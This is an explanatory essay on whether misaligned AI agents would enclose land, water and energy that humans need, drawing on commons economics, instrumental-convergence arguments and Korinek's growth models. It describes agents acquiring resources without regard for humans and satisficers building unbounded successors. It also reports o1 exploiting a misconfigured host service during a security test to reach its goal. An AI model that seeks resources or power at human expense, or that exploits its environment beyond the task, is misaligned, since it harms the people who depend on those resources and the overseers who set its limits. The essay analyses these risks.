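# Would advanced AI agents leave natural resources open to humans?

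## What a commons is, and how one is closed or opened

Human life depends on land, water, energy, minerals and sunlight, and societies have had different rules about who may use them. Some resources have an owner who can keep other people out. A village or a government controls others, and a few, such as the open ocean for most of history, were available to anyone who could reach them. The question is what would happen to these arrangements if most economic activity passed to AI agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act over time towards goals, including goals that no human gave them.

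In a river valley, a few thousand farmers might water their crops from the river and wells, graze animals on the slopes and cut firewood in the forest above. AI agents could dam the same river upstream to generate power, use its water to cool data centres and cover the fields with solar panels. If the agents came to control the valley, they might fence off all of it or only the parts they needed. They might later let the farmers back in, or a rule might require them to. How likely each outcome is depends partly on the kind of resource, and the river, fields and forest are different kinds.

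### Kinds of resource and kinds of ownership

Economists classify resources by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether keeping people out, by fences or by law, is expensive. Both are true of a common-pool resource. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990) gives groundwater as an example. Once total use approaches the rate at which the aquifer refills, each user's pumping makes pumping more expensive for the others. Fisheries, wildlife, open range and forests are also common-pool resources.

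Using a private good also leaves less for others, but its owner can easily exclude them, as with grain in a locked barn. A public good is hard to exclude people from, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A flood forecast for the valley is just as useful to one farm when the neighbouring farm has heard it too. A fenced field is close to a private good, and whoever controls the field also controls the sunlight that falls on it. A resource can move from one class to another, because how hard it is to exclude people depends on the available technology. An agent with cheap sensors and drones might easily close a forest that is too large for any village to patrol.

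None of this determines who owns the valley. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, shared the 2009 Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on shared resources. In *Private and Common Property Rights* (2000), she complained that lawyers and economists kept confusing the type of resource with the rules under which people hold it. A common-pool resource can come under any of four regimes, which Feeny and colleagues define roughly as follows.

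| Regime | Who can exclude others | The valley under this regime |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | Nobody | Anyone who arrives may pump, graze and cut wood |
| Common property | A defined group of users, who also regulate their own members | The farmers share the water by rules they made themselves |
| Private property | A person or a firm, usually with the backing of the state | One owner controls the valley and may sell it |
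| State property | A government | A ministry decides who may pump, graze or build |

Most places mix these types. A farmer may own a field outright, share a canal with neighbours and need a state permit to fish.

Ownership can also be divided into separate rights. In 1992, Edella Schlager and Ostrom distinguished five: to enter a place (access), to take things from it (withdrawal), to regulate its use and improve it (management), to decide who else may come in (exclusion), and to sell or lease these powers (alienation). In her chapter for Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom reports that groups on inshore fisheries and irrigation systems managed their resources well when they could exclude outsiders but could not sell their rights. This evidence does not fit well with the view, often held by economists, that real property must include the right to sell. For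 people shut out of an enclosed valley, the important distinction is between access and withdrawal. A rule that lets them walk along the river gives them access but no food, because farming requires the right of withdrawal.

### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known argument about shared resources leaves out common property. In *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, the central passage of a 1968 essay in *Science*, the American biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds one animal receives all the proceeds when he sells it, which Hardin valued at nearly +1. The extra grazing harms everyone's herd, so he bears only a fraction of the loss, which Hardin put at −1. He therefore adds the animal, then another, and every other herder reasons the same way.

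A little algebra, which is not in Hardin's text, shows how each herder's interest differs from the group's. If an extra animal is worth 1 to its owner and does total damage *c*, shared equally among *n* herders, the owner gains 1 − *c*/*n*. He therefore benefits from adding it as long as *c* is less than *n*. The group gains 1 − *c*, so it loses once *c* is greater than 1. With twenty herders, each one has a reason to keep adding animals until the next animal does twenty times as much damage as it is worth. Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all", and he saw only two remedies, private ownership and government control.

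Hardin's reasoning is sound for the pasture he described, where nobody can turn away a newcomer or limit a neighbour's herd. But that is a case of open access. Under common property, a group keeps outsiders out and limits how much its members use. Ostrom made this reply at length in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, which compared shared resources that had lasted for generations with others that had collapsed. Feeny and colleagues, reviewing the evidence in the same year, agreed with Hardin about open access, citing the depletion of whales in the open ocean. They also found that communities that held a resource in common usually managed to keep outsiders away. Japanese fishing cooperatives had legally guaranteed rights to coastal waters, and lobster fishers in Maine defended their territories with threats and quiet violence, without legal backing.

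Critics of Hardin often cite a comparison of grasslands in northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. *Revisiting the Commons* (Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, 1999) reports that about three-quarters of the pasture in the Russian part had degraded and more than a third in the Chinese part, compared with a tenth in Mongolia. Russia had put herders into permanent state collectives. China had done the same and later divided the pasture among households, while Mongolia had let herding groups keep moving between seasonal pastures. The figures show that neither of Hardin's remedies, state control and privatization, is reliable. They cannot show that group ownership caused Mongolia's better result, because the three countries differ in much besides their property rules.

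In a later essay, which The Garrett Hardin Society has put online, Hardin conceded that, judging by his critics, the biggest mistake in his 1968 paper was leaving out the word "unmanaged". But he still described a managed commons as either socialism or private enterprise, and a village that runs its own pasture doesn't fit either description well.

Ostrom had first looked for particular rules that the long-lived systems had in common, and found none. What they shared was more general, and she called these regularities design principles. There are eight:

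1. The boundaries of the resource are clear, and so is the list of people who may harvest from it.
2. What each user may take fits local conditions and the labour, materials or money that the user puts in.
3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The users themselves, or monitors who answer to them, watch both the resource and the people using it.
5. Penalties for breaking a rule are graduated, so that a minor offence brings a small one.
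6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
7. Outside governments do not challenge the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small units of government sit inside larger ones, which deal with matters that cross between them.

The principles have held up fairly well. Michael Cox coded 33 papers in which other scholars had tested them, and Ostrom reports that 24 were moderately or highly supportive and five were negative. But the principles are meant to explain why some arrangements last, not why people create them. They also come from human communities whose members lived off the resource and could talk to one another. In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, anonymous subjects who could not communicate overharvested much as Hardin would have expected.

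A more serious difficulty for the valley is that its farmers could govern their river by all eight principles and still lose it to agents that did not recognise their rules. Morrow and Hull, in a criticism that Ostrom discusses in the Ingram and Hong volume, argued that clear boundaries are of little use unless the users can defend them against outsiders. Feeny and colleagues likewise traced many failures of common property to politically or militarily powerful groups who took the resource.

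*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles to the data, computing power and energy that people might pool to build AI systems. In that paper AI is what people share, whereas in the valley AI agents are competing users and possibly the owners.

### How the English commons were closed

Enclosure turns a resource that many could use into one that an owner can close to others. The word comes from English farming. Before enclosure, many villagers used land that belonged to somebody else, usually the lord of the manor. They could graze a cow on the common, cut turf for fuel, gather wood, and put animals on the open fields after the harvest. The land was seldom open to everyone, since local custom and manor courts decided who could use the common and often how many animals each household could keep on it.

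Parliament ended these rights parish by parish, through several thousand local acts, most of them passed between about 1760 and 1830. Commissioners surveyed the land, cancelled the common rights and divided the ground into separate plots. Compensation was usually land, with plots going to the lord of the manor, the owner of the tithes and villagers who could prove a legal right of common. Cottagers who had used the common by custom or with someone's permission often received nothing. Some villagers who received a small plot had to sell it because they could not afford to fence it or pay their share of the legal costs.

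There were economic and legal arguments for enclosure. Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, an encyclopedia entry Hardin wrote late in life, quotes the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who asked in 1832 why cattle on a common were "so puny and stunted" and why the common was so much barer than the enclosed land beside it. Ostrom notes that jurists of the time believed all property began with single proprietors occupying land, and that this belief helped to justify the takeover of communal holdings. Neither argument resolves the cottager's complaint, since total output can rise while the people who lost the common become poorer. Whether they received anything depended on whether they had a right to use the common or had used it only because nobody stopped them.

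### Two ways to reopen an enclosed resource

The same distinction applies when a closed resource becomes available again. In this report, "reopening the commons" means making an enclosed resource available again for general human use. The term is not established in economics or law, and it covers two quite different situations.

In one, the owner stops excluding people, perhaps because guarding the resource isn't worth the expense or because the owner doesn't mind visitors. The owner still holds the title and can start enforcing it at any time. Users have little reason to conserve anything, since whatever they leave may go to someone else or be closed to them next year. Something close to this happened by accident in Nepal. Feeny and colleagues describe how the government, alarmed by deforestation, nationalised the forests in 1957, many of which villages had been managing in common. In practice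 the forests became open to anyone, and deforestation sped up. Ostrom found that governments in many developing countries took legal title to resources that they had neither the money nor the staff to guard.

In the other situation, a rule grants access, and the owner has a duty to let people in, willing or not. Early in the twentieth century, the governments of Oregon and Washington kept a salmon fishery open as public policy by stopping local fishermen from restricting entry. In 1976, Nepal's government began experimenting with returning communal rights to villages. Ostrom defines a property right as an enforceable authority to do particular things, and adds that one person's right implies a duty for someone else. Access by rule therefore lasts only as long as the rule is enforced. A farmer with a legal right to river water still depends on the dam operator's permission unless a court,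 a government or some other power can make the operator release the water.

Reopening a resource does not by itself protect it. If the valley were open to every human without limit, the farmers would face the same problem as the herders in Hardin's pasture, and they would need rules among themselves for much the same reasons as before the agents came. The salmon case is a warning because the states kept the fishery open by preventing the people who fished it from limiting the catch.

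### The assumption about AI agents

The scenario assumes a world with many capable AI agents. Some may be superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks, and some are misaligned, meaning that their goals conflict with what their makers intended. In the hardest case, an agent's goals give no weight to humans at all. Such an agent is not necessarily hostile, but it is indifferent to a failed harvest. It therefore has less reason to limit its use than Hardin's herder, who bears a share *c*/*n* of the damage because his own animals eat the grass. An agent that wants the river only for cooling loses nothing when the crops die. Its own interest gives it no reason to hold back unless someone makes it pay for the damage or the damage reaches something it needs.

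This scenario does not describe present systems. Today's AI agents own no land or water rights, and they run on machines that belong to companies, governments and other human owners. Researchers can put them in a comparable position only in a simulation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which four copies of a language model drew on a shared energy reserve and overdrew it when demand exceeded what the reserve could replace. The researchers had instructed each copy to keep its own electricity supply running, so the result is evidence about how agents pursue a goal they are given. It doesn't show which goals, if any, they would develop on their own.

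## How much AI agents would use, and when Earth becomes too small

AI agents might want to use the valley to cool computers, prove theorems or make paperclips. How much of it they would take depends on whether the same resources are useful for such different goals, and on whether an agent ever has enough.

### Why different goals lead to the same resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous. An AI can pursue almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can still do work), and it has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the lecture, Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any advanced system unless its designers explicitly counteract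 them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, adds that an agent that acquires resources early can use them for longer and can keep others from using them. An agent might therefore claim resources before it needs them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general thesis, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that a few instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Acquiring resources is one of these goals. Even an agent that cared only about the valley could use the rest of the solar system to build computers that work out better ways of running the valley, and defences to keep others out. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could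 go on using resources after the last one, repeatedly checking that it had made them properly. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but if checking used up nothing the agent cared about, it would have no reason to stop. Impatience wouldn't stop it either, because an agent that gives less weight to later gains also gives less weight to what it must later give up to get them.

Bostrom's strongest claim about acquiring resources concerns a "singleton", a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals, that also has self-copying machines that take few resources to build. He expected agents without such technology to find many acquisitions not worth the resources they required. He also thought that rivals of similar power would complicate the argument in ways nobody yet understood. A valley full of competing agents falls under this less settled case.

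*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. It divides the universe into regions and models an agent whose utility is the sum of the values it assigns to their final states. Suppose the agent values every state of region *h*, where humans live, equally. Let *u* be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without taking anything from *h*. If some way of extracting resources from *h* returns at least as much as it uses, and those resources make possible an outcome worth more than *u*, then every optimal plan interferes with *h*, because the agent loses nothing it values by stripping the region.

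The theorem also implies that Earth's energy would still be worth something to an agent even though space holds far more, a fact often offered as reassurance. Richer sources elsewhere may only be a reason to go there first. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives roughly 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly 10⁸ joules in plants and other biomass. The biomass therefore stores about as much energy as ten days of sunlight provide, so an agent looking for energy would want the valley's fields for solar panels far more than its forest for firewood. However, the model has only one agent, which can work out the best possible plan. Other agents appear only as part of an environment whose reactions it can already predict.

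### From useful to sought

A weak version of the thesis is almost true by definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states it formally. Let Π₁ be the plans open to an agent now and Π₂ a larger set that includes them all. If the old plans keep their value and the agent gives up nothing to keep them available, the best result in Π₂ is at least as good as the best in Π₁, though not necessarily better. In practice, acquiring resources takes time, changes the surroundings and provokes other people, so the agent usually has to give something up to keep the old plans available.

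Critics argue that an agent would not necessarily pursue everything that would be useful to it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. He argues that rationality alone would bias a superintelligent agent with random desires towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but allows that the bias towards having more choices can overlap with it in particular decisions. In the valley it often would, since holding water rights gives an agent more choices.

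In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) also draws an agent's goals at random but finds more truth in the thesis. He finds that power, which for him includes resources, is a convergent goal. But an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants often cannot rank its options by power. For example, a river may give more power to an agent that needs cooling, while a forest may give more to one that needs timber. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

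A third philosopher, David Thorstad, objects to how much power the argument assumes agents would seek. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he remarks that money would serve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. He argues that anyone predicting catastrophe must show that agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That is a fair demand on arguments about extinction, but the farmers could lose the valley to much less ambitious agents if several of them wanted cheap electricity and cooling water.

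The scruples Thorstad describes would not protect humans in the hardest case, where an agent gives them no weight. He doubts that developers would produce such an agent. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider infecting people with tumours to speed up the research. But a refusal in conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when running a dam.

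### Goals that an agent can satisfy

*Instrumental Convergence*, from the online companion to the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares resources to petrol: drivers have many destinations, but almost all of them stop to refuel. Drivers also leave once the tank is full, and an agent might likewise take only what it needs. Gallow gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stockpiling resources would delay the delivery, so a rational agent with that goal wouldn't do it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions a goal that would even limit an agent's growth, which is to use as few resources as possible.

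Designers could try to train this kind of restraint. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) lists traits for an AI agent, written in the first person. One begins "I am content with enough". Another gives a formula for how the agent values a change of *x* dollars in its own resources, *u*(*x*) = −exp(−α*x*), where a larger α makes the agent more cautious. The value *u* stays below 0 however large the gain, but falls without limit as losses grow. With α at 0.001 per dollar, the agent would turn down a 50-50 bet that risked more than about $693, however large the prize. Such an agent would be unlikely to try to seize a valley if the attempt might fail.

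But *u* still rises a little with every extra dollar. If the agent could take the river with no risk and no effort, the formula alone would favour taking it, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps checking its paperclips, so the limit has to come from the trait of contentment. The traits apply only to the agent's own resources. When the agent acts for a user who wants the highest expected return, it follows the user's preferences, so even a contented agent could buy up the valley for that user.

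Limiting what each agent uses also does not limit the total. If every agent stopped at one gigawatt, 20,000 of them would use as much power as humanity does now. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AI agents can copy and split themselves, and that whatever their goals, they need money, energy and above all computing power. Each agent therefore needs some minimum amount of resources, and the minimum total rises as agents copy themselves.

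### One agent that never has enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that resources would stay open to humans just because some AI agents were content with what they had. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he accepts that some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but points out that others, such as Elon Musk, keep going. One agent that keeps expanding is enough to use up what the others leave.

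Simple arithmetic supports Yudkowsky's point. If an agent starts with 1% of all industry and doubles its holdings every year while everyone else's stay the same, after seven years it will own more than the rest combined. But it can only grow this way if the contented agents let it have the land, metals and power it needs. They could refuse to sell or stop it by force, and Bostrom noted that a late starter may find everything within reach already taken. So Yudkowsky's point holds where resources are unclaimed or for sale, or where their owners can't defend them.

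Yudkowsky also expects developers to replace any AI that stops early. He thinks that if OpenAI built one that retired to the woods with a small solar panel, the company would call it a failure and build another. He already sees a tendency to keep going in o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. During a security test, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured service on the host machine, launched a new copy of the program and made the copy print the hidden text o1 was looking for. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, but much weaker evidence of unlimited demand, since the task had an end and o1 reached it.

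Developers also do not always profit from building agents that want more resources. A customer who asks an agent to order milk does not want it to buy the dairy. Some firms will want more land and electricity and will prefer agents that pursue them, but this pressure comes from the firms' own ambitions. Once agents ran most of the economy, human developers might no longer choose what agents are like, and competition could partly determine which kinds survive. Arbel and colleagues expect AI-run companies that squander their resources to run out of money and computing power. That would eliminate wasteful agents, but it would eliminate agents content with what they have only if fast growth were necessary for survival.

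Yudkowsky's more technical claim is that restraint is unstable, because a lazy agent might find that the easiest course is to build an energetic one to do its work. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same worry about "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting any plan that is good enough. A satisficer may build a successor with no such limit, since that plan is good enough, but many other plans are too, so it won't necessarily do so. An agent that disliked expansion in itself would rank such a plan near the bottom, provided its designers had managed to make the dislike cover what its successors do.

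On balance, bounded goals are possible, and developers can probably train some agents to have them. Total demand would stay bounded only if nearly all agents had such goals, they didn't multiply without limit, and they or somebody else restrained the exceptions.

### How fast demand could grow

Demand for computing today comes from human firms and their customers. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres, for AI and everything else, used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity use. That is an average of 47 gigawatts, about a quarter of 1% of humanity's total energy use of roughly 20 terawatts (TW). The share of electricity can be far larger locally. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office, and by then the grid operator had almost stopped connecting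 new ones around Dublin. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres directly consumed about 66 billion litres of water in 2023.

Full automation could lead to much larger figures than these. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an economy could grow if AI could do all human work, using robots for the physical part. He assumes no other new technology and no AI that improves itself into superintelligence. He argues that today's economy could not use many more factories because it lacks the workers to run them. If factories could also build robot workers, output could go into more factories, which would build more workers.

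Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and tables of the machines and buildings each industry holds. His article does not print the algebra, but the standard version uses three quantities. Let *x* be the list of all industries' outputs, *A* the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, and *B* the machines and buildings it must own per unit of output. If all output left over after replacing the used-up inputs goes into new capacity, then *x* = *Ax* + *gBx*, where *g* is the rate at which the whole system can grow with its proportions unchanged.

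Binder finds that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If half of all output went to human consumption, it would double every 20 months. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that a tenfold rise in their cost would barely slow growth. The first doubling would take longer because the machines that make robots are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again.

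According to Binder, minerals would not stop this growth. Mining is about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown to several times its size, while coal and gas would last much longer but damage the climate. An economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

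Most of the uncertainty lies in Binder's assumption that machines can do everything. He contrasts his result with a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade, and objects that this analysis essentially froze AI at its 2023 abilities. Even if humans still had to do one task in twenty, he argues, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. He also doubts that regulation would hold, because a country that allowed the robots would be vastly richer within a few years.

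The production figures are averages from an economy that has already built on convenient sites, and a much larger economy would have to use worse ones. Binder concedes that he leaves out the rising cost of raw materials, though he expects better production methods to more than make up for it. His article discusses minerals, oil and climate but not land, fresh water or waste heat. Land is an irreproducible factor, an input whose supply nobody can increase. None of the 402 industries makes it, so a growth rate calculated from what industries can make for one another can't be used to predict when land will run out.

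### How many doublings Earth has room for

The table gives a rough answer by comparing energy use with sunlight. It is arithmetic, not a forecast. It starts from 20 TW and assumes that energy use grows as fast as output, at either of Binder's two approximate rates. It leaves out the slow first years, which would make each date later.

| Doublings | Power use | Roughly equal to | Doubling every year | Doubling every two years |
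|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,280 TW | 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs | 6 years | 12 years |
| 13 | 164,000 TW | All the sunlight that strikes Earth | 13 years | 26 years |
| 44 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ TW | The Sun's whole output | 44 years | 88 years |

At 2% growth a year, a more familiar pace, each doubling takes 35 years and the first six take about 210 years. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, so the lower rows only show how quickly repeated doubling turns a small share of the available energy into all of it. They don't predict what machines would do.

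Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat. Nuclear plants release heat that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, and power beamed down from space brings in heat from outside. If either supplied the 1,280 TW of the first row, Earth would have to shed about 1% more heat. By the law of radiation, that would warm the surface by roughly 0.7°C, before feedbacks such as extra water vapour added more. At thirteen doublings, the same law gives an average surface temperature above 80°C. Machines can run at temperatures that kill crops, so heat might ruin the valley well before it harmed the agents.

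Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover, as on pale desert sand. Their limit is area. A good site yields perhaps 40 watts per square metre of panel, averaged over nights and seasons. At that rate, 1,280 TW would need about 32 million square kilometres, slightly more than the area of Africa. Two more doublings of energy use would take 128 million of the world's 149 million square kilometres of land. Panels twice as efficient would delay this by only one doubling of energy use.

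Agents that kept growing would therefore have to move most of their industry into space. By then, the sunlight that reaches Earth, about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, would be a tiny part of what they could collect. The pressure on farmland would come earlier, around the sixth to eighth doublings, if ground-based solar panels were still the cheapest source of power.

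## How humans could be outbid for land and energy

Suppose AI agents respect property rights, and buy or rent any field, water right or grid connection they want from its owner at the market price. Farmers could still lose their fields, because many are tenants, and when a lease ends the landlord may get a far better offer from a data centre.

In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek compares this prospect with the centuries before the Industrial Revolution. Land then limited how many people an economy could feed, so it was far more valuable than labour. Economists call such an economy Malthusian. Industrialisation made machines and factories plentiful, workers became the scarce input, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. If AI systems and robots could do all human work, factories could produce labour too, leaving land, raw materials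 and perhaps energy as the scarce inputs.

### Humans and machines on the same footing

*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) models humans and machines in the same way. Both absorb part of the economy's output, supply labour, and multiply or die out depending on how much they absorb. Economists usually treat only people as agents who consume, and machines as objects that people invest in. In this model, humans absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and spare parts. If there are *L*ᵢ units of type *i* and each absorbs *x*ᵢ, the number in the next period is *L*ᵢ′ = *G*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ, where *G*ᵢ is a growth function. The amount at which *G*ᵢ equals 1, so that numbers hold steady, is subsistence for humans and upkeep for machines. The model also includes one factor that can't be reproduced, *T*, such as land or energy.

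Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, counts investment in the US national accounts as output absorbed by machines. By this measure, machines absorbed 18% of GDP in 2018, while human consumption accounted for 68%. People made those investments for their own benefit, so the figures are not evidence that machines were competing with anyone. They only roughly indicate how much of the economy already goes into building and replacing machines.

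Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, draws a curve of all the combinations of humans and machines that an economy could support indefinitely, and calls it the absorption frontier. If each machine uses more output than it adds, every extra machine reduces the number of humans the economy can support. If machines are productive enough, the first ones add more than their upkeep, and the surplus can feed more humans than the land could support without them. But as machines multiply, each has less land to work with, so each new one adds less than the last. Once a new machine adds less than its upkeep, adding more reduces the number of humans again.

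In the simplest case, machines can do any human job, and output is *Y* = *T*ᵅ(*A*ₕ*L*ₕ + *A*ₘ*L*ₘ)¹⁻ᵅ. Here *T* is land, α is the share of output that goes to its owners, *L* is the number of humans or machines, and *A* is the labour each one supplies. Each human needs subsistence *s*ₕ, and each machine needs upkeep *s*ₘ. Korinek shows that machines can raise the number of humans only if (1 − α)*A*ₘ/*s*ₘ is greater than *A*ₕ/*s*ₕ. If α is one half, a machine must supply more than twice as much labour per unit of upkeep as a human does per unit of subsistence, because an additional worker on crowded land then adds only half of what the average worker there produces.

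Where the economy settles on the frontier depends on who receives the rent, the income from owning a scarce resource. At the point with the most humans, machines earn only their upkeep, while humans collect wages and all the rent on *T*. Korinek remarks that one could describe these machines either as human property or as "emancipated but broke". At the other end, machines collect the rent and produce only for machines. In this model, an agent that buys chips and electricity is a customer too, which counters the argument that an economy will always need human customers.

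The general model predicts that if machines keep becoming more productive, human wages and population will shrink towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that humans keep all the rent. The second is that machines have no use for the land and energy that human goods require, but crops and solar panels compete for the same sunlit land. The third is that machines still need some kind of human labour, which is true today but would not be under full automation.

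Korinek's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, goes further and predicts that superintelligent entities will eventually push the vast majority of humans below subsistence. The model supports this only if the rent goes to someone other than those humans. Its Malthusian assumption that population growth rises with income is also doubtful, since birth rates in rich countries have fallen as incomes rose. But that objection applies only to prosperous populations, because people who cannot afford food will die however birth rates respond to income.

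### A worked example

Let output *Y* be the square root of labour *L* times land *T*, *Y* = √(*LT*), which is Korinek's simplest case with α at one half. A human and a machine each supply one unit of labour, and a machine costs *w* a year to run. One more unit of labour adds 0.5√(*T*/*L*) to output. Firms add machines until this falls to *w*, which happens when *L*/*T* = (0.5/*w*)². No employer will then pay a human more than *w*, since a machine does the same work for *w*. One more unit of land adds 0.5√(*L*/*T*) to output, which equals 0.25/*w* at this ratio, and competition among tenants raises the rent to that amount.

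The table shows the incomes of two people as machines become cheaper to run. One owns nothing and lives on a wage. The other owns 0.04 units of land, and the last column shows only the rent from that land. Each person needs 0.2 a year to survive.

| Machine upkeep and wage, *w* | Labour per unit of land | Rent per unit of land | Landless worker's income | Rent on 0.04 units of land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
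| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

From the first row to the last, wages fall tenfold and rent rises tenfold. Output per unit of land also rises tenfold, from 1 to 10, so the economy is much richer. But the landless worker earns a quarter of what he needs and starves, though nobody has stolen from him or broken a contract. The landowner has the same skills and faces the same wage, and he survives only because he owns land and can live on the rent without working.

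### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage

David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, from 1817, holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. It is economists' standard reply to the fear that a more productive rival will leave someone with nothing to sell. In the MIRI essay on sunlight, Yudkowsky illustrates the law with two countries, then argues that it won't save humans.

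Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania is slower at both and needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If instead Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, both still end up with 30 of each, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Trade helps because Freedonia could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, while Sylvania could make only 1.5, so both gain by swapping two buns for each hot dog. They would still gain if Freedonia became a hundred times faster at everything, since neither ratio would change.

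But the law guarantees only that Sylvania will do at least as well by trading as it would alone, which may not be enough to live on. Yudkowsky objects that the law also assumes everyone's labour will remain available, even though a worker may earn less than it costs to keep him alive, or produce less than someone else could with the land he lives on.

Suppose that the Freedonians, now a hundred times faster, can also copy themselves cheaply, and that kitchens are the only thing in short supply. A Sylvanian makes one hot dog an hour in a kitchen where a Freedonian could make about 167, so the Freedonian can afford to pay a hundred hot dogs an hour in rent. A Sylvanian who owns the kitchen will do very well by accepting that offer, but one who rents it will lose the kitchen and any means of making something to trade.

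Korinek quotes a 1983 prediction by fellow economist Wassily Leontief that the human role in production would shrink as the horse's role in farming had when tractors arrived. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough as well as ever, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its feed. Unlike horses, though, people can own land, and those who do could live comfortably on rent from the owners of the machines that replaced them.

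*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised September 2025), points out that total real spending on horses and sailboats has gone up and down without approaching zero. It also cites Korinek's conjecture that people may go on paying other people for childcare, sport, the arts and religious services after machines can do everything. This is plausible, but the customers would mostly be humans, because an AI agent that gives no weight to humans has no reason to prefer a human nurse or footballer. Such work can therefore support people without land only if other humans have an income from something besides work.

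### Whether humans could simply trade with one another

If machines have no use for human labour, humans could in principle ignore them and go on growing food, building houses and cutting hair for one another. That economy already produces enough for humans to live on, and the machines would not make them any worse at the work.

In the worked example, this succeeds if the humans have land. One person with 0.04 units of land and no machines produces √0.04, or 0.2, which is exactly subsistence. A community that keeps at least that much land per head can survive without outside trade. If it began with one unit per head, it could lose 96% of its land before anyone starved. Real farmers would run short of food much sooner, because extra labour makes up for missing land less easily in a field than in the square-root formula. A community with no land could still trade services such as haircuts,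 but it could not grow food.

The landowners in such a community would also have to turn down good offers. With machine upkeep at 0.05, an owner of one unit of land can rent it to machines for 5. If he instead hires humans at a living wage of 0.2, he employs 6.25 of them and keeps 1.25. He would do better to rent the land to machines and give 0.2 a year to each person he would have hired, which would leave him 3.75.

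Keeping machines off the land is thus an expensive way to feed people, provided those who collect the rent will share it or can be made to. If the owner won't share, or is an AI agent that doesn't care about humans, the higher rent doesn't help people without land. The choice between giving people money and reserving property for them also appears in Korinek's list of policies.

### Fixed factors in models of growth

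The worked example gives half of all output to landowners, far more than they receive today. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources below 5% and find no clear rise in it. With a 5% share, output is *L*⁰·⁹⁵*T*⁰·⁰⁵. If labour per unit of land rises a hundredfold, as it did between the first and last rows of the table, the wage then falls by only about a fifth, while rent rises about 79-fold.

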